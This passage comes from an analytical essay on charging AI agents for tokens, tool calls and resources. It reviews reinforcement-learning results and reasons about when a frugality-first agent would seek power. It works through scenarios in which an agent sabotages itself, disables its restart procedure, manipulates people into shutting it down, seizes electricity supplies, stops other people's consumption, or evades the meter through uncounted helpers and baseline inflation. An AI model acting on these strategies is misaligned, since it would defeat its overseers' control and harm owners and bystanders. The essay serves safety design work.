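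Their results fit this account only partly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a plain linear penalty and compared it with a version trained by a closely related method without one:

| Test | Accuracy without charge | Accuracy with charge | Tokens without charge | Tokens with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy) | 85.1% | 76.1% | 1,921 | 421 |
| AIME 2025 (hard) | 25.0% | 23.3% | 11,202 | 10,160 |

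The largest loss came on the easy test, where a fixed charge should have been too lenient. Their fix compares correct answers only with each other and weakens the charge on questions that the model often gets wrong. With both changes, the model scored 85.0% on GSM8K using 1,211 tokens and 26.5% on AIME 2025 using 9,616. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the AIME score fell to 21.9%, which supports their first diagnosis. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the difference is between one and two questions.

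A hard limit can distort the comparison too. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave overlong answers a score of −1 and wrong answers 0. If six of eight answers run over the limit and the other two are short and wrong, the average is −0.75. The two wrong answers score above it, so they have positive advantages and training reinforces them. To prevent this, the researchers clip the advantages so that they are never positive for a wrong answer or negative for a correct one. Together with other changes, this shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 39%. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 71.1%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary GRPO.

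### Charging only correct answers

The usual repair is to charge for length only when the answer is correct. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives a widely used version, due to Arora and Zanette:

$$c\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr).$$

Here $z$ measures how far an answer's length is from the average for correct answers to the same question, and $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a correct answer scores between 0.5 and 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one by being short. *CARE-PO* (2026) gets the same ordering by multiplying the value of a finished task by an efficiency factor, and notes that subtracting a penalty for each step doesn't guarantee this ordering.

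This repair worked for the shopping model. When the RecGPT team charged only answers that passed a quality check, and only for tokens above a fixed budget, 97.4% of answers contained reasoning again and quality rose to 74.0%. With budgets fitted to each request and several other refinements, quality reached 78.6% with a median of 14 tokens. When Wang and colleagues did the reverse and let the conciseness score count for wrong answers as well, performance on their validation questions fell by 9.8%.

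A token charge that applies only to correct answers can still make a model less accurate. The penalty that Peng and colleagues criticised was of this kind, but it had no upper limit, so a long correct answer could score below a wrong one. Even with a limit, training can favour short answers that are correct less often. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, long answers are correct 80% of the time and score 0.6 when they are, and short answers are correct 60% of the time and score 0.9 when they are. Long answers then average 0.48 and short ones 0.54, so training favours the short answers. The model gives more wrong answers even though every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. A true lexical priority would compare the chances of being correct first.

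The repair also puts the task first and frugality second, which is the wrong order for deterring acquisition. Suppose an agent under the same reward has a 40% chance of success, and a million times as much computing would make success certain. It scores at most 0.4 on average if it stays frugal and at least 0.5 if it takes the extra computing, so it takes it. Putting the task first makes sense for a mathematics tutor, whose owner wants correct answers and would like them to be short.

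The powered penalty has the same priorities, and its charge also weakens as use grows. Ling and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it on easy problems. On GSM8K, the average answer shrank from 1,629 tokens to 218, while accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024, the average answer shrank from 12,816 tokens to 9,056, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. This is a good result for a reasoning model, but the penalty adds at most 0.4 to the charge for a 100-token answer, however long the answer gets.

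In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026), a controller decides how long another model should keep reasoning. Penalizing the controller for going over budget gives it a reason to stop early on unsolved questions. To counter this, the paper lowers the reward for a wrong answer as the unused budget grows. An agent under this reward does better to use its whole budget whenever it expects to fail.

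More selective charges may avoid some of these trade-offs. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step contributes to the correct answer and places most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. It reports that reasoning became 56.3% shorter on average, while accuracy rose by 4.3%.

### Charges on tool calls and money

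Tool calls are closer to the resources that worry designers. An agent may call a search engine, run a program or move money between accounts, and some of these actions have lasting effects. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on 20 simulated services, including banking, shopping and email. They gave each job a free allowance $B$, equal to the number of calls in a known solution plus half as many again, and charged for $n$ calls at a rate of

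$$0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}.$$

A job that needs four calls has an allowance of six. They trained Qwen3-4B with this charge, with the same charge but no slack in the allowance, and with no charge:

| Charge | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No charge | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of tasks that take several exchanges, training with the strict charge led to a lower score than training with no charge, while the lenient charge led to a higher one. This is consistent with the idea that charges help only within a certain range of strengths, but the evidence is weak. The same score moved by 6.4 points when Abdelaziz and colleagues changed only the model that had written the training examples, and they treated that difference as noise. Their charge also requires knowing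 in advance how many calls a task needs.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, estimate this from the agent's own attempts. Their agents had learned to run Python programs for elementary arithmetic. The remedy multiplies the reward for an attempt with $n$ calls by

$$d + (1 - d)\,e^{-\beta(n - n_{\min})},$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, $n_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any successful attempt and $\beta$ sets the strength. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, extra calls can reduce its reward by at most a sixteenth. If all 16 succeed, extra calls can remove nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues argue that a uniform penalty would suppress useful tool calls on hard questions.

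On four question-answering tests, their version of Qwen2.5-7B made 2.08 tool calls per question, compared with 2.87 under ordinary GRPO, and its average score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. In mathematics it made slightly more calls, 0.99 against 0.96 under ordinary GRPO. They also made some attempts run without tools and changed how training weighted individual tokens, so the charge may not be the only cause of these results.

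Other recent designs scale the charge to a budget. *CARE-PO* counts one call as a third of a budget when a job should take three calls and as a tenth when it should take ten. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) gives a search agent a bonus for the share of its budget it saves, but only if its answer is correct. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* adapts DAPO's penalty to tool calls, so that the penalty for one call over the limit is 0.1 with a budget of five and 0.01 with a budget of 50. Once the overspending is large enough, the penalty flattens, so further calls add no penalty, as with a truncated barrier charge.

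*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* also doesn't test what training under the hard cut-off on spending would do. It describes such training as impractical, partly because the available tools keep changing, and instead uses a learned model of the tools to guide the agent's choices as it works.

Low tool use doesn't prove that a charge was too strong, because models can also stop using tools when there is no charge. *ParaVT* (2026) describes one such model, built to understand video, whose tool use fell from 2.5 calls per attempt to none within seven training steps. To attribute low tool use to a charge, researchers need to compare the agent with one trained without the charge.

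### Work that the meter misses

In the shopping model, the meter counted reasoning tokens but not those in the final search, so the model could in principle have moved its reasoning into the search. The RecGPT team had closed this gap by giving a score of −1 to any answer that contained several searches or an explanation after the search.

They also checked for a subtler kind of evasion. At one stage of training under the length charge, the model had cut its reasoning to a single token, which might have been a compressed code for its conclusions. Deleting the token lowered quality by 11 points, but swapping it for a token from another answer changed quality by only 0.2. The token seems to have marked where the answer should begin, without carrying any hidden reasoning.

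Length collapse is the more common way around these charges. The Llama model that answered in nine tokens stopped reasoning rather than finding a way to reason in fewer tokens, and it kept whatever reward it could earn by guessing or from memory. These experiments are a poor test of whether a model would raise its own limit, because the training software counts the tokens and the models have no tool for changing the count.

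Developers themselves sometimes move reasoning out of the text that a token charge would count. *Selective Latent Thinking* compresses written reasoning into a model's internal calculations. The phone version of the shopping model writes no visible reasoning and instead works through a short internal sequence, which can grow longer for difficult requests. A meter that counted written reasoning would record zero for the phone version, however much computing it did.

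## Can an agent devoted to frugality still seek power?

Putting frugality first has so far produced agents that do too little. But an agent that cares above all about low resource use might also do too much, if taking control of something would keep the total down. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent ranks low use above everything else.
2. It expects more use in future unless it intervenes.
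3. It can't prevent that use simply by stopping.
4. It can intervene by means that the meter doesn't count.

If all four hold, intervening lowers the metered total, and nothing else the agent cares about can outweigh that. Control over the power supply, or over the people who assign work, would let the agent prevent resource use in many circumstances, so it has instrumental value for this agent, much as money does for others.

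A fixed price on resources can already give an agent a motive to seek power, and ranking frugality above everything else makes that motive unlimited. Suppose an agent could persuade a city to close a workshop just by talking, which isn't metered. The closure would save 10 metered units but lose the agent a job worth 60. At a fixed price of 5 per unit, the saving is worth 50, so the agent would leave the workshop open, but it would close the workshop if the job were worth only 40. An agent that puts frugality first would close it however much the job was worth.

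The other premises depend mostly on the meter.

### What the meter covers

Designers could draw the boundary of the meter in at least four places, and each invites its own odd behaviour from an agent that wants a low reading:

| The meter counts | Cheapest way to a low reading |
|---|---|
| The agent's use while it runs | Switch itself off |
| The agent's use over all time | Switch itself off and prevent new assignments |
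| All use for the task, by anyone | Do the job more cheaply than others would, or get it cancelled |
| Everyone's use, for any purpose | Stop other people's consumption |

Under the narrowest meter, an agent that uses one unit an hour does best to switch itself off in the first minute. Nothing after that counts, so the agent has no future use to prevent and the argument for seeking power fails. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an exploratory essay on charging agents for their own thinking, describes a milder case in which an agent works through increasingly hard puzzles and is charged for its computing time. Once the charge for further computing would exceed the gain, the agent may do best to turn itself off. If the puzzles are hard enough, it may give up at the start.

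Switching off is harmless only if the agent can switch itself off. If only people can shut it down, it has a reason to make them do so, perhaps by breaking something valuable. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, partly because this would avoid some dangerous instrumental goals. They consider the objection that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argue that their proposal can overcome it. However, Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems about agents in general, which suggest that those meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to get a shutdown button pressed or prevent it from being pressed, even when they lose something by doing so.

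If the meter covers the agent's use over all time, switching off may not be enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will restart the agent, and that it would then use 100 units. Stopping now leaves an expected use of 10 units. The agent could lower that figure by erasing its own files, or by doing its first job so badly that nobody offers it another. These are acts of sabotage and don't require much power. But controlling whoever assigns its jobs would be more reliable, and in that case the second and third premises do hold.

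An agent that puts frugality first can still be useful if the meter counts everyone's resource use on the task. If a repair crew would use 100 units to light a street corner and the agent can light it with 20, the agent lowers the reading by doing the job. Unfortunately, it could lower the reading to zero by getting the street closed, because nobody would then need to light it.

Charging a capable streetlamp controller for everyone's resource use revives the argument that it would remove humans for wasting energy. In the original argument, the motive comes from the task, because energy that people use today can't light the corner in the distant future. A five-year limit on the task weakens that argument considerably, since the controller is unlikely to run short of energy in five years. A charge on the controller's own use weakens it further, because removing people would take a lot of resources.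 But a charge for everyone's use gives the controller a new reason to stop people from using resources, however short the task.

A convex charge makes this much worse, even without an absolute ranking. Suppose a town uses a million units over the five years and the controller's charge is the square of that total. Cutting use by one unit would lower the charge by about two million. The lighting job is worth at most 18,260 to the controller, so stopping a neighbour from using a single unit would be worth more than a hundred times as much as the whole job. The designers could shrink the coefficient until one unit counted for only 4.5, but then the marginal charge would barely change over the range of the controller's own use. The charge would in effect be a fixed price again, and the controller would still gain 4.5 for every unit it stopped the town from using.

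Designers could instead charge only for use above some baseline. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review the choice of baseline for agents penalized for changing the world. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make. Naiff and Goel call this the interference problem. An agent charged for consumption above last year's level would want to stop the town from growing. If the baseline is instead what would have happened without the agent, the town's ordinary growth no longer counts. However, an agent that had used 20 units could still bring the total back to the baseline by preventing somebody else from using 20. Counting only increases in each person's use would remove that credit, but designers would have to forecast what each person would have used without the agent.

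### If every step counts

A narrower meter doesn't give the agent a reason to interfere with strangers, but it leaves more uncounted resource use for the agent to exploit. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes this difficulty for charges on thinking, where designers want the agent to be responsible for thinking that it delegates to other programs, but not for all future thinking by humans. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole in some measures that discourage an agent from increasing its own abilities. The agent can create a second agent, outside its control, whose actions the measure doesn't cover. An agent charged for resources could similarly use a program running on someone else's account. It could also use persuasion, since writing a letter to the mayor takes almost no electricity.

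The best defence of the frugal agent supposes that the designers have closed these gaps, so that the meter counts every step, including planning and any work by helpers. Let $U_{\text{stop}}$ be the use that the agent expects if it stops now. Let $I$ be the use that an intervention requires and $U_{\text{after}}$ the use that the agent expects once the intervention is complete. The agent intervenes only if

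$$I + U_{\text{after}} < U_{\text{stop}}.$$

If the meter covers only the agent's use while it runs, $U_{\text{stop}}$ is close to zero and no intervention can do better. If it covers all time and there is a 10% chance of a restart that would use 100 units, $U_{\text{stop}}$ is 10. If the agent can use three units to disable the restart procedure and cut that chance to 1%, the expected total is $3 + 1 = 4$, so it disables the procedure. If the initial chance of a restart were only 2%, stopping would leave an expected use of two units, so the agent would stop without intervening.

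Ambitious projects usually fail this test. Seizing a data centre would take computing time, equipment and years of upkeep. If the seizure were expected to prevent 10 units of use, it would pass only if the whole operation used fewer than 10.

The cost of planning helps too. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* illustrates it with a slot machine that prints tickets worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many as they like but can cash only the best one. If the best ticket so far is worth $x$, another ticket improves on it by an average of

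$$\frac{(1-x)^2}{2}.$$

If each ticket costs $c$, the player should therefore stop once $x$ reaches $1 - \sqrt{2c}$. If tickets are free, the player should stop only at a perfect one. At a price of 0.02, a ticket worth 0.8 is good enough. Similarly, an agent charged for the resources it uses to think may settle for an ordinary plan before it finds a clever way to escape the charge. An agent that puts low resource use above everything else would buy no tickets. It would search for an intervention only if it expected the search to prevent more resource use than it required.

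This protection can disappear suddenly. If the agent happens to find a way to delegate its thinking without being charged for it, it can search for further loopholes without restraint. According to the essay, if the chance of such an escape stays constant at each step, the agent will almost certainly escape eventually. At 0.1% per step, the cumulative chance passes 99% within 5,000 steps.

The defence also fails when the meter counts everyone's resource use, even if the meter is accurate. An agent that uses 100,000 units to seize a power station, and thereby prevents a million units of consumption, easily passes the test.

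### Using less, and being less likely to use too much

The defence works for an agent that minimises its expected resource use, but not for one that minimises its chance of exceeding a budget, as an agent following the "Safety First" axiom would if an overrun were the unsafe outcome.

Suppose the budget is 10 units. If the agent stops now, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a fault or a restart will take its use above 10. If it first takes control of the building's electricity supply, the chance falls to 0.9 in a million. Its probabilities of staying within the budget are

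$$0.9999990 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9999991.$$

The second number is larger, so the agent takes control of the supply. Because the two plans don't tie, it never considers their other consequences. It would make the same choice even if taking control ruined the task, bankrupted the owner or left a hospital without power.

Metering every step doesn't prevent this, because use within the budget incurs no charge. The agent would prefer to take control even if doing so used eight of the ten units, as long as it lowered the overall chance of an overrun. An agent that minimises expected use would instead refuse any intervention that used more than it was expected to save. If an overrun meant 100 extra units, cutting its probability by 0.1 in a million would save an expected 0.00001 units, so the agent would refuse any intervention that used more than that.

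Most of the original argument's premises also hold for the budget-keeping agent with almost no further assumptions. The agent only has to see some chance of going over budget, even if it expects little future use, and stopping rarely reduces that chance to exactly zero. Whether it then seeks power depends mainly on whether power would lower the chance further.

### Checking without end

This agent resembles one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described, whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could acquire more and more resources to recount them and repeatedly test them against the specification. Each test would achieve less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do. In *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online discussion of the example, one commenter suggests a simple remedy in which the designers charge the agent for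 resources, including those used by any agents it creates to act for it.

Even a small charge is enough to stop the agent from recounting forever. Suppose having exactly 32 paperclips gives a reward of 1, there is a 1% chance that the first count was wrong, and each recount finds and corrects nine out of ten remaining errors. The first recount adds 0.009 to the expected reward, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If each recount incurs a charge of 0.0001, the agent stops after two recounts, whereas with no charge it would never stop.

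The discussion's main puzzle concerns a different remedy, asking only for some level of certainty, such as 99%. The agent might then worry about whether it was really 99% certain, and so on without end. The proposed solution is to have the program halt automatically when the agent reaches 99% certainty, so that the agent doesn't need to know it has done so. One commenter doubted that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep the halting rule. Writing the rule into the agent's goals instead would give it a reason to tamper with its own beliefs.

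In *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, another commenter suggested limiting the energy used by all activity under the AI's control. Someone replied that Bostrom had considered very similar ideas and still thought that constraining the AI would be extremely difficult. Much depends on how the limit is written into the agent's goals. If the agent gives absolute priority to minimising its chance of exceeding the limit, it no longer needs to recount paperclips, but it has a reason to keep inspecting its electricity meter. The meter might be misreading, or a helper program might still be running somewhere, and each inspection could find a fault in time to correct it. Inspections use some of the energy budget, so the agent eventually stops inspecting unless it can use somebody else's equipment to do it.

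An agent that minimises its resource use has much less reason to check. It can't undo past use, so checking helps only if the check is likely to save more resources than it consumes.

### Absolute priorities under risk

Moral philosophers face a similar problem with rules that allow no exceptions. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, describe a skier who is about to cause several people's deaths, perhaps without meaning to. The only way to save them is to kill the skier. If an absolute rule forbids killing someone who poses a threat unintentionally, how sure must a rescuer be that the skier intends to kill them?

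Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the question to any view that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. He finds three possible answers: the rule might apply whenever there is any chance of breaking it, only when breaking it is certain, or only when the chance exceeds some threshold. He thinks all three have serious problems.

If any chance of breaking the rule counts, the rule determines every decision, because nearly every act carries some chance of breaking it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's description of people "huddled in the corner, not daring to move", for fear of raising the probability that they will kill someone. Like the idle agent, these people do nothing, but only because moving adds to the risk. If locking up their neighbours would reduce it, the same priority would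 require them to do so.

If the rule applies only when breaking it is certain, it has almost no effect, since almost nothing is certain. An agent with a budget could then take a 99% chance of exceeding it whenever the task reward was high enough.

A threshold is more promising because it removes the motive to seek power in most cases. If the agent ignores any chance of an overrun below 1 in 100,000, it has no reason to take over the electricity supply to reduce that chance from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. But if the chance after stopping is slightly above the threshold, the agent is still willing to do anything to bring it below.

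Small risks also add up. Two jobs that each have a 0.9-in-100,000 chance of an overrun are acceptable individually, but together they exceed the threshold. After a million such jobs, at least one overrun is practically certain. Huemer objects to this kind of threshold because if each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, doing both should be right as well.

Applying the threshold to the whole series is the obvious reply, but it can forbid too much. Huemer tests it with criminal trials and an absolute rule against punishing the innocent. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk over millions of trials will almost certainly exceed it, so the rule would forbid nearly any system of courts. Huemer adds that the result depends on whose trials count. If each jury counts only its own, one might convict at 95% certainty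 while another needs 99% because the second has already convicted someone who might be innocent. Similarly, an agent that kept a running total would refuse a job that a newly installed one could accept. Near its limit, it might also try to prevent new assignments.

Another reply is to apply the threshold to each possible victim separately. Huemer imagines a 10% threshold and a soldier who could end a war in two ways. He could shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Each civilian in those cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule forbids the shooting and allows the bombing. A separate risk limit for each account would have the same flaw. An agent could not take a 10.1% risk of overdrawing one account by a single unit, but could pick one of ten accounts at random and empty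 it.

Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, tries to make thresholds work within a ranked list of utilities. He illustrates the main difficulty with a pile of ten million identical-looking pills. Suppose a person may ignore risks below one in five million. If one pill is poisoned, they can ignore the risk and give a friend a pill for a headache. If ten are poisoned, the risk is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if they treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of only one in ten million, so they can ignore all ten. They could ignore each harmless pill in the same way, and so ignore every possible outcome. Similarly, an agent could ignore a serious risk of an overrun by dividing it into enough separate causes.

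The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach suggests ignoring outcomes only if they are improbable compared with the most likely one. Martin Smith points out that this rule always leaves something to consider, but that its verdict still depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. He proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, rather than improbable, where an abnormal outcome is one that would need a special explanation. Drawing one particular poisoned pill needs no special explanation, so it can't be ignored, however finely the outcomes are divided. But this test may not restrain the budget-keeping agent. If random memory faults are a normal part of running a computer, the agent could not ignore even a very rare overrun caused by one, and would still go to any lengths to make it rarer.

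Barrington identifies other problems with ignoring small risks. A doctor who ignores risks below one in 500,000 would be indifferent between a vaccine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient and another that is a hundred times safer. The size of the harm also makes no difference. Someone who ignores the chance of hitting a pedestrian would be as willing to drive a car rigged to set off the world's nuclear weapons on impact as an ordinary car. An agent that ignores small risks would likewise treat a tiny chance of using one unit too many the same as an equal chance of using a billion too many.

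Barrington's alternative is to discard acts that are too likely to break the rule, then choose the best of the rest by ordinary expected value, without ignoring anything. An agent that worked this way would have no special reason to keep lowering its risk once it had an acceptable plan. If its ordinary values included a charge on expected use, it would also prefer a small overrun to a large one. The designers would still have to decide what it should do if every plan were too risky.

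Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. If a certain violation of a rule has a finite weight $W$, a chance $p$ of violating it has weight $pW$. With a penalty of a million for exceeding the budget, an agent would sacrifice at most 0.1 in task reward to cut the risk from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. But it would also deliberately exceed its budget to gain more than a million in task reward.

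## When does acquiring resources now reduce later charges?

The budget-keeping agent took control of an electricity supply to further reduce a small chance of going over budget. An agent under a more ordinary charge may also have reason to acquire resources, because some of them lower its later charges, much as insulating a loft cuts a household's heating bills. A stronger charge can discourage or encourage such acquisitions, depending on whether the meter counts them and how quickly the agent has to make them.

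### What the equipment is worth

Let $x$ be the agent's use and $K$ the amount of equipment it has, where more equipment means a lower charge. The best payoff the agent can get is

$$V(K) = \max_x\,[R(x) - C(x, K)].$$

A little more equipment lowers the charge on what the agent is already doing. The agent may then change how much it does, but for a small change in equipment this second effect is negligible. The agent had already stopped where one more unit would add as much to the charge as to the task reward, so moving slightly from that point gains almost nothing. Economists call this result the envelope theorem:

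$$V'(K) = -\frac{\partial C}{\partial K} \quad \text{at the chosen } x.$$

One more unit of equipment is worth the amount by which it lowers the charge at the agent's chosen level of use. If the equipment lowers the charge by saving metered units, that amount is the marginal charge times the number of units saved.

A steeper charge makes equipment that reduces resource use more valuable to an agent with a fixed job, as long as the marginal charge rises at the level of use the job requires. If the job takes 10 units and the charge is the square of use, equipment that halves use lowers the charge from 100 to 25, saving 75. Doubling the charge doubles the saving to 150.

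If an agent can choose how much work to do, raising the charge may instead make resource-saving equipment less valuable to it. Suppose each unit of work is worth 20 to the agent and normally takes one metered unit. Under a squared charge, it does 10 units of work for a net payoff of 100. With equipment that halves metered use per unit of work, it does 40 units for a net payoff of 400, so the equipment is worth 300. If the designers double the charge, the payoffs fall to 50 without the equipment and 200 with it. The equipment is then worth only 150, because the agent does less work with it. Under the original charge, the equipment also has the unwelcome effect of raising the agent's metered use from 10 units to 20, even though each unit of work takes half as much.

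### A 20-unit purchase

The fixed job described earlier takes 10 units a period. Suppose the agent can spend 20 units on equipment that halves its use from the next period onwards, and the designers charge each period separately. Under the squared charge, buying the equipment raises that period's use from 10 to 30 units and its charge from 100 to 900. The equipment then saves 75 a period, so the savings exceed the added 800 after 11 periods. Under a flat charge of 10 per unit, ordinary use is also charged 100 a period, but the purchase adds only 200 and then saves 50 a period. The savings equal the added charge after four periods and exceed it after that.

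The table adds a fourth-power charge, scaled so that it also comes to 100 at 10 units:

| Charge per period | Added by buying at once | Added by buying over ten periods | Saved per later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10x$ | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| $x^2$ | 800 | 440 | 75 |
| $x^4/100$ | 8,000 | 1,074 | 94 |

Convexity strongly deters buying all at once. An agent with five years of monthly periods ahead would make the purchase under the first two charges but not under the third, where it would need 86 months of savings to break even. But the table also shows larger savings under steeper charges. If somebody gives the agent the equipment, or the agent buys it with money that the meter doesn't count, only the savings matter, so the steepest charge gives the agent the strongest motive to acquire it.

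Gradual purchases fall in between. Buying two units a period for ten periods adds 44 to the squared charge each period, or 440 in all, whereas at a fixed price the total is 200 however the agent spreads the purchases. If the equipment works only when complete, each period of delay forgoes a saving of 75, so the agent does best to buy over two periods. If the equipment comes in ten parts, each of which cuts use by half a unit from the period after it arrives, the agent can buy one part a period and come out ahead in the tenth period, two periods sooner than if it had bought everything at once. Its charge never exceeds 144 a period.

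The same comparison appears in the economics of pollution permits. In *Pollution permits, Strategic Trading and Dynamic Technology Adoption* (2011), a firm adopts cleaner equipment only if doing so costs no more than the compliance costs it expects to avoid, which depend partly on how long the scheme lasts. By the same reasoning, an agent whose term ends after four more periods has no reason to buy the equipment under any of the three charges, unless it can obtain it without paying the metered 20 units.

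Lighter use also weakens the motive. For a job of four units, halving use saves 20 at the fixed price but only 12 under the squared charge. Halving saves more under the squared charge only when use starts above about 6.7 units a period. The first reductions also save the most under the squared charge. Cutting use from ten units to five saves 75, but cutting it from five to nothing saves only another 25. At the fixed price, each cut would save 50.

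### Solar panels under a rising price

Electricity pricing in California created a similar situation for households. From 2007 to early 2014, Pacific Gas & Electric customers paid 12 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for their first units of electricity each month and 28 to 48 cents for units in the highest tier. Solar panels reduced a household's metered total, and the money spent on them did not count toward that total.

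*The Private Net Benefits of Residential Solar PV* (Borenstein, 2015) estimates that the tiers added slightly over \$7,000 on average to the lifetime value of a rooftop system installed in early 2014, compared with a flat price that would have raised the same revenue. This was nearly as much as the federal tax credit. The heaviest users of electricity bought most of the systems, while the tiers reduced the incentive for households with below-median use. Many systems were only large enough to replace electricity on the highest tiers, as one would expect if the first reductions save the most.

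These figures measure the incentive, but we can't use them to work out how many households bought panels because of it, since heavy users also tend to be richer. Borenstein also cites evidence that households respond more to the average price than to the marginal price. An agent that calculates its charges exactly might respond more strongly than these households did.

### When total use comes first

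Suppose an agent must do its task, so it can't stay idle, and it prefers the way of doing the task that has the lowest total use. It buys the 20-unit equipment whenever it expects more than four later periods, because the equipment saves five units in each of them. With five later periods, the purchase lowers total use from 60 units to 55. If the meter doesn't count money, the agent buys the equipment however much it costs the owner.

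At a fixed charge of 10 per unit, those five units would be worth 50, so an agent wouldn't acquire the resources if doing so lowered its task reward by more than 50. Under the squared charge, it wouldn't acquire everything at once to reduce its charges over five periods. Giving the charge absolute priority removes the limit set by task reward, and applying the charge to total use over the whole run removes the limit on acquiring everything at once.

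### The streetlamp's generator

The critic who suggested that the streetlamp controller would buy a generator imagined it first making itself more intelligent and earning the money on the stock market. Once its own thinking no longer adds to the charge, the controller puts generators on all the lamps and takes over the world so that nobody can interfere with them. The critic conceded that so much thinking might use more resources than it saved, but doubted that this would be true for projects of realistic size.

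If the meter counts only power from the utility company, the first part of the story is plausible. A generator that lowers metered use from 10 units to zero saves 100 a month under the squared charge, or 6,000 over 60 months. If there were a 10% chance that somebody would remove the generator at the start, preventing this would be worth 600 to the controller. That is a reason to lock up the generator, but it is hardly enough to justify trying to take over the world.

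A greater danger is that the generator removes the cap. If each unit of power is worth 20 to the controller however much it has, the squared charge limits it to 10 units from the utility. Power from a generator carries no charge, so each additional generator is worth as much as the first. The charge on utility power is still convex, but the controller no longer needs utility power.

If $G$ covers everything directed towards the goal, as the engineer intended, the charge includes the generator, its fuel and the money spent on it. Buying the generator is then worthwhile only if it lights the corner with fewer resources overall, which makes it comparable to the 20-unit purchase. The controller might still buy one and protect it, but the owner might well want a generator that saved resources. The engineer's definition would in principle also cover the critic's other example, a duplicate controller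 built without a meter.

The engineer acknowledged that "resources directed towards this goal" is hard to define in a way a machine can use. But a controller able to invent the generator plan must already understand cause and effect, so the engineer thought its builders would have solved that problem. The critic found this fairly convincing.

I think it is only half right. A controller that buys a generator to lower its lighting charge must represent the connection between the two, and could probably list the resources involved if asked. But the charge will count those resources only if the designers connect it to that knowledge. Being able to work out a quantity doesn't make it part of the controller's objective, which still refers to the utility bill even if the controller predicts that bill perfectly.

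The definition is also hard to apply in some cases, even for people who fully understand the situation. Suppose the controller buys a 20-unit generator, uses a tenth of its output for the lamp and sells the rest. The purchase adds 800 to the squared charge if the designers attribute the whole generator to the lamp, but only 44 if they attribute a tenth of it. Both are defensible ways to divide a shared cost, and the controller has a strong incentive to favour the second. Money in the bank is even harder to attribute, because the controller may not have directed it towards anything yet.

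Designers could avoid asking what a resource is for by charging the controller for everything it acquires. Stock market profits would then count as soon as the controller made them. But the controller would also be charged for money it was only looking after for its owner, and would still not be charged for favours that other people owed it. Counting resources that other people use would cover more of these cases, but could give the controller a motive to interfere with strangers, as metering everyone's use does.

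Electricity markets have a version of the generator problem. *Money for nothing*, a study of schemes that pay customers to use less power, describes "behind the meter switching", in which a customer moves its use between two energy sources so that its metered use falls. In the clearest known cases, customers used switching to raise the baseline against which the scheme measured their savings.

### Charges relative to past use

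Designers often don't know how many resources a job should take, so they may be tempted to charge an agent only for what it uses above its own past level, or baseline. The agent then has a reason to use more now, because a higher baseline reduces its later charges.

A fixed price can cancel out entirely when the baseline is the agent's own past use. Suppose an agent pays 10 for each unit above its average over the previous five periods and is credited 10 for each unit below it. An extra unit adds 10 to the current charge, but it also raises each of the next five baselines by a fifth of a unit, which lowers each of the next five charges by 2. These reductions total 10, so an agent that doesn't discount the future faces no net charge for extra use, except near the end of its term.

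Convex charges don't help deter acquisition if a trial period sets the baseline. Suppose each unit is worth 20 to the agent, and after the trial it pays the square of any use above its trial level for 60 periods. It will always use 10 units more than its baseline, so each extra unit of baseline is worth 20 per period, or 1,200 over the 60 periods. Even if the designers also charge the square of its use during the trial, the agent will use 610 units then, instead of the 10 it would use if the trial didn't set the baseline.

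Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, derive a similar result for schemes that pay customers to cut their electricity use on certain days. If the baseline is the average over $N$ ordinary days, one extra unit on one of those days is worth

$$\frac{M r}{N},$$

where $r$ is the payment per unit saved and $M$ is the expected number of paid days that the baseline will affect. With a payment of 10, a five-day baseline and two such days, an extra unit is worth 4. The customer will inflate the baseline if doing so costs less.

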